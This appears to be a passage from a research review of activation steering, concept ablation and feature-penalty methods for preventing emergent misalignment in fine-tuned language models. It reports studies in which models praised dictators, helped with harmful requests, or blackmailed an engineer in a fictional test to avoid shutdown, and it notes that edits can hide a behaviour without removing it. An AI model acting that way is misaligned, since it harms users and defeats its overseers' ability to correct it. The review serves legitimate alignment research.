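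By the same reasoning, subtracting the vector during training should backfire, because the weights would have to learn $d+c$. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers subtracted a direction for harmful behaviour while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length lowered the rate. Each result comes from a single training run.

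Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned the models on data that encouraged either flattery or hallucination (making things up), after which the models had trait scores of 89–100%. The table shows the effects of the strongest steering, in percent. The last two columns show how many of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark the fine-tuned model answered.

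| Model | Trait in the data | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flattery | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Flattery | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Flattery | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

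The traits weakened, most of them only slightly. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering got stronger, and the answers stayed coherent. A developer who checked only those things would have missed a large change in how often the models refuse harmful requests.

Most of that change was an improvement, though much of it probably just undid damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models far more willing to help with harmful requests. But with flattery data, Llama answered slightly more of the HarmBench requests. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in a second test, up from 42%, even though its HarmBench score had not changed.

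Subtracting the vectors after training looked more effective, with trait scores below 6%. However, Tang and colleagues did this to the original models, which had scored only 4–34% beforehand, so the two uses can't be compared directly. In one case, subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama also cut the coherence of its answers to 40%.

### Blocking a trait while the model trains

A model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of insecure code may start praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful test for corrections because researchers can try to prevent the broad change while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

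Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced, removes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so that training can't make use of them. If the columns of $U$ are the unwanted directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, every activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

The effect of an edit depends heavily on when it is made. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model had learned to produce the output its training data warned against. Switching off the relevant features while the model ran left the rate of unwanted output at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the same features switched off reduced the rate to zero, with a modest loss of coding ability.

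Nadaf found a similar difference in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf derived the directions from the model before any harmful training, by comparing its activations on identical text under prompts that described the speaker as reckless or as careful. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing them from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

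But the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice in the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. That score comes from the same judgement of how aligned an answer is, so it isn't a fully independent measurement. Still, we can't tell from this experiment whether the method stopped the lesson from spreading or stopped the model from learning it at all.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, got around this more successfully. They compared a normal copy of Llama-3.1-8B with a misaligned one and looked for autoencoder features that had changed. They kept 20 that passed a test in both directions: pushing the feature one way made the normal model misaligned, and pushing it the other way made the misaligned model better. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy with an added penalty,

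$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{0})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{0}-z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its strength in the original model. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves past its original strength in the harmful direction, so the model can still use these features as it did before, which it could not do if a direction were removed altogether.

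BLOCK-EM reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, mostly bad advice on subjects such as health and law. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The features came from experiments with financial advice alone but carried over to other subjects. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests, BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off than preventative steering, steering after training, or prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour during training.

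Longer training brought the misalignment back, even with a strong penalty. A second search, run on the model after the misalignment returned, found new features in the same layer that could control the behaviour. Blocking both sets of features kept misalignment lower. It seems that the penalty blocked the easiest way to learn the behaviour, and that the model eventually learned it another way.

### Was the behaviour removed or hidden?

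BLOCK-EM's relapse shows why a low score soon after an edit isn't enough. Nadaf tested a weight edit more directly. The edit changed the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they no longer wrote along the persona directions. Nadaf then added those directions back to the activations at increasing strength and recorded when the model began to favour misaligned answers. If the edit had removed the disposition, this should have taken more strength than in the unedited model, but it took the same amount. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

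This is a demanding test, because an edit that stops a model from producing a signal may not stop later layers from responding to it. A model could fail the test and still behave well in ordinary use. But a prompt that invited the bad behaviour also brought back the preference for misaligned answers, without any direct edit to the activations.

Nadaf's other two weight edits also failed. One subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that had made a model misaligned. That component made up only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did nothing useful. All three edits used a similar method to translate activation directions into weight changes, and that method may have been wrong. The failures therefore count more against choosing weights by their match to an activation direction than against weight edits in general.

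Later training can also bring a behaviour back without undoing the edit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them in ordinary ways. The change to the weights persisted even in runs where the old behaviour returned. Finding an edit still in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works.

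Corrections to models that are already misaligned have mostly been partial. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested one of the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty raised its score on a test of honesty from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, well above the 56.3% it scored before the fine-tuning. But misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

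*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that subtracting a misalignment direction suppressed misalignment more strongly in four model families. In one family, random directions sometimes worked too, so the effect there may not be specific to misalignment.

### Edits compared with training

Changes to ordinary training can prevent or reduce some of these problems. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping fine-tuning earlier usually avoided emergent misalignment entirely and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. This didn't work for fine-tuning on bad medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and couldn't be separated from learning the task. In models that handle both images and text, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that further training on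 harmless examples reduced misalignment more than steering did. The further training lowered the misalignment score from about 71 to 41, so it didn't remove the problem either.

Training can hide a behaviour just as an edit can. Anthropic had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on similar scenarios improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Such training also makes the test less useful as a warning, as *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* points out.

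Training that taught reasons generalised more widely. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although the training never put the model itself in such a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

Other attempts to teach good behaviour through documents have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the final stages of training. The effects tended to disappear once the model learned to reason at length, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. OpenAI calls these early negative results and still hopes other versions of the method will generalize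 better.

An edit doesn't have to be perfect to compete with training. But researchers have so far tested the two on different behaviours and in different models, so the results are hard to compare. A more informative test would apply both to the same unwanted behaviour with the same computing budget, and have people who worked on neither design the audit.

### When an edit is worth trying

The clearest advantage of such edits is that they can save time and labelled data. Wang and colleagues' edit took less than a tenth as long as the training methods they compared it with, and SHIFT needed no new labelled data. BLOCK-EM requires more work, because someone has to produce a misaligned model first to find the features.

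Edits are also easier to undo. A user can switch off a steering vector, and anyone who kept a record of a weight edit can subtract it. Subtracting the edit restores the original model exactly only if the model has not been trained since, because later training adapts to the edited weights.

The evidence is still narrow. Most experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results for the two 70-billion-parameter models were mixed. Most checks for side effects tested only general ability, so they would have missed a change in refusals. People can also use the same tools to remove a model's safeguards.

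How easily others can inspect an edit depends on how its designers specified what to remove. With SHIFT, anyone can read the list of 67 features and object that one of the 55 removed was relevant. With a persona vector, the examples used to produce it determine what is removed. If every flattering example was also warm and every honest one was curt, subtracting the vector will make the model colder, and inspecting the vector's thousands of numbers would not make that obvious in advance.
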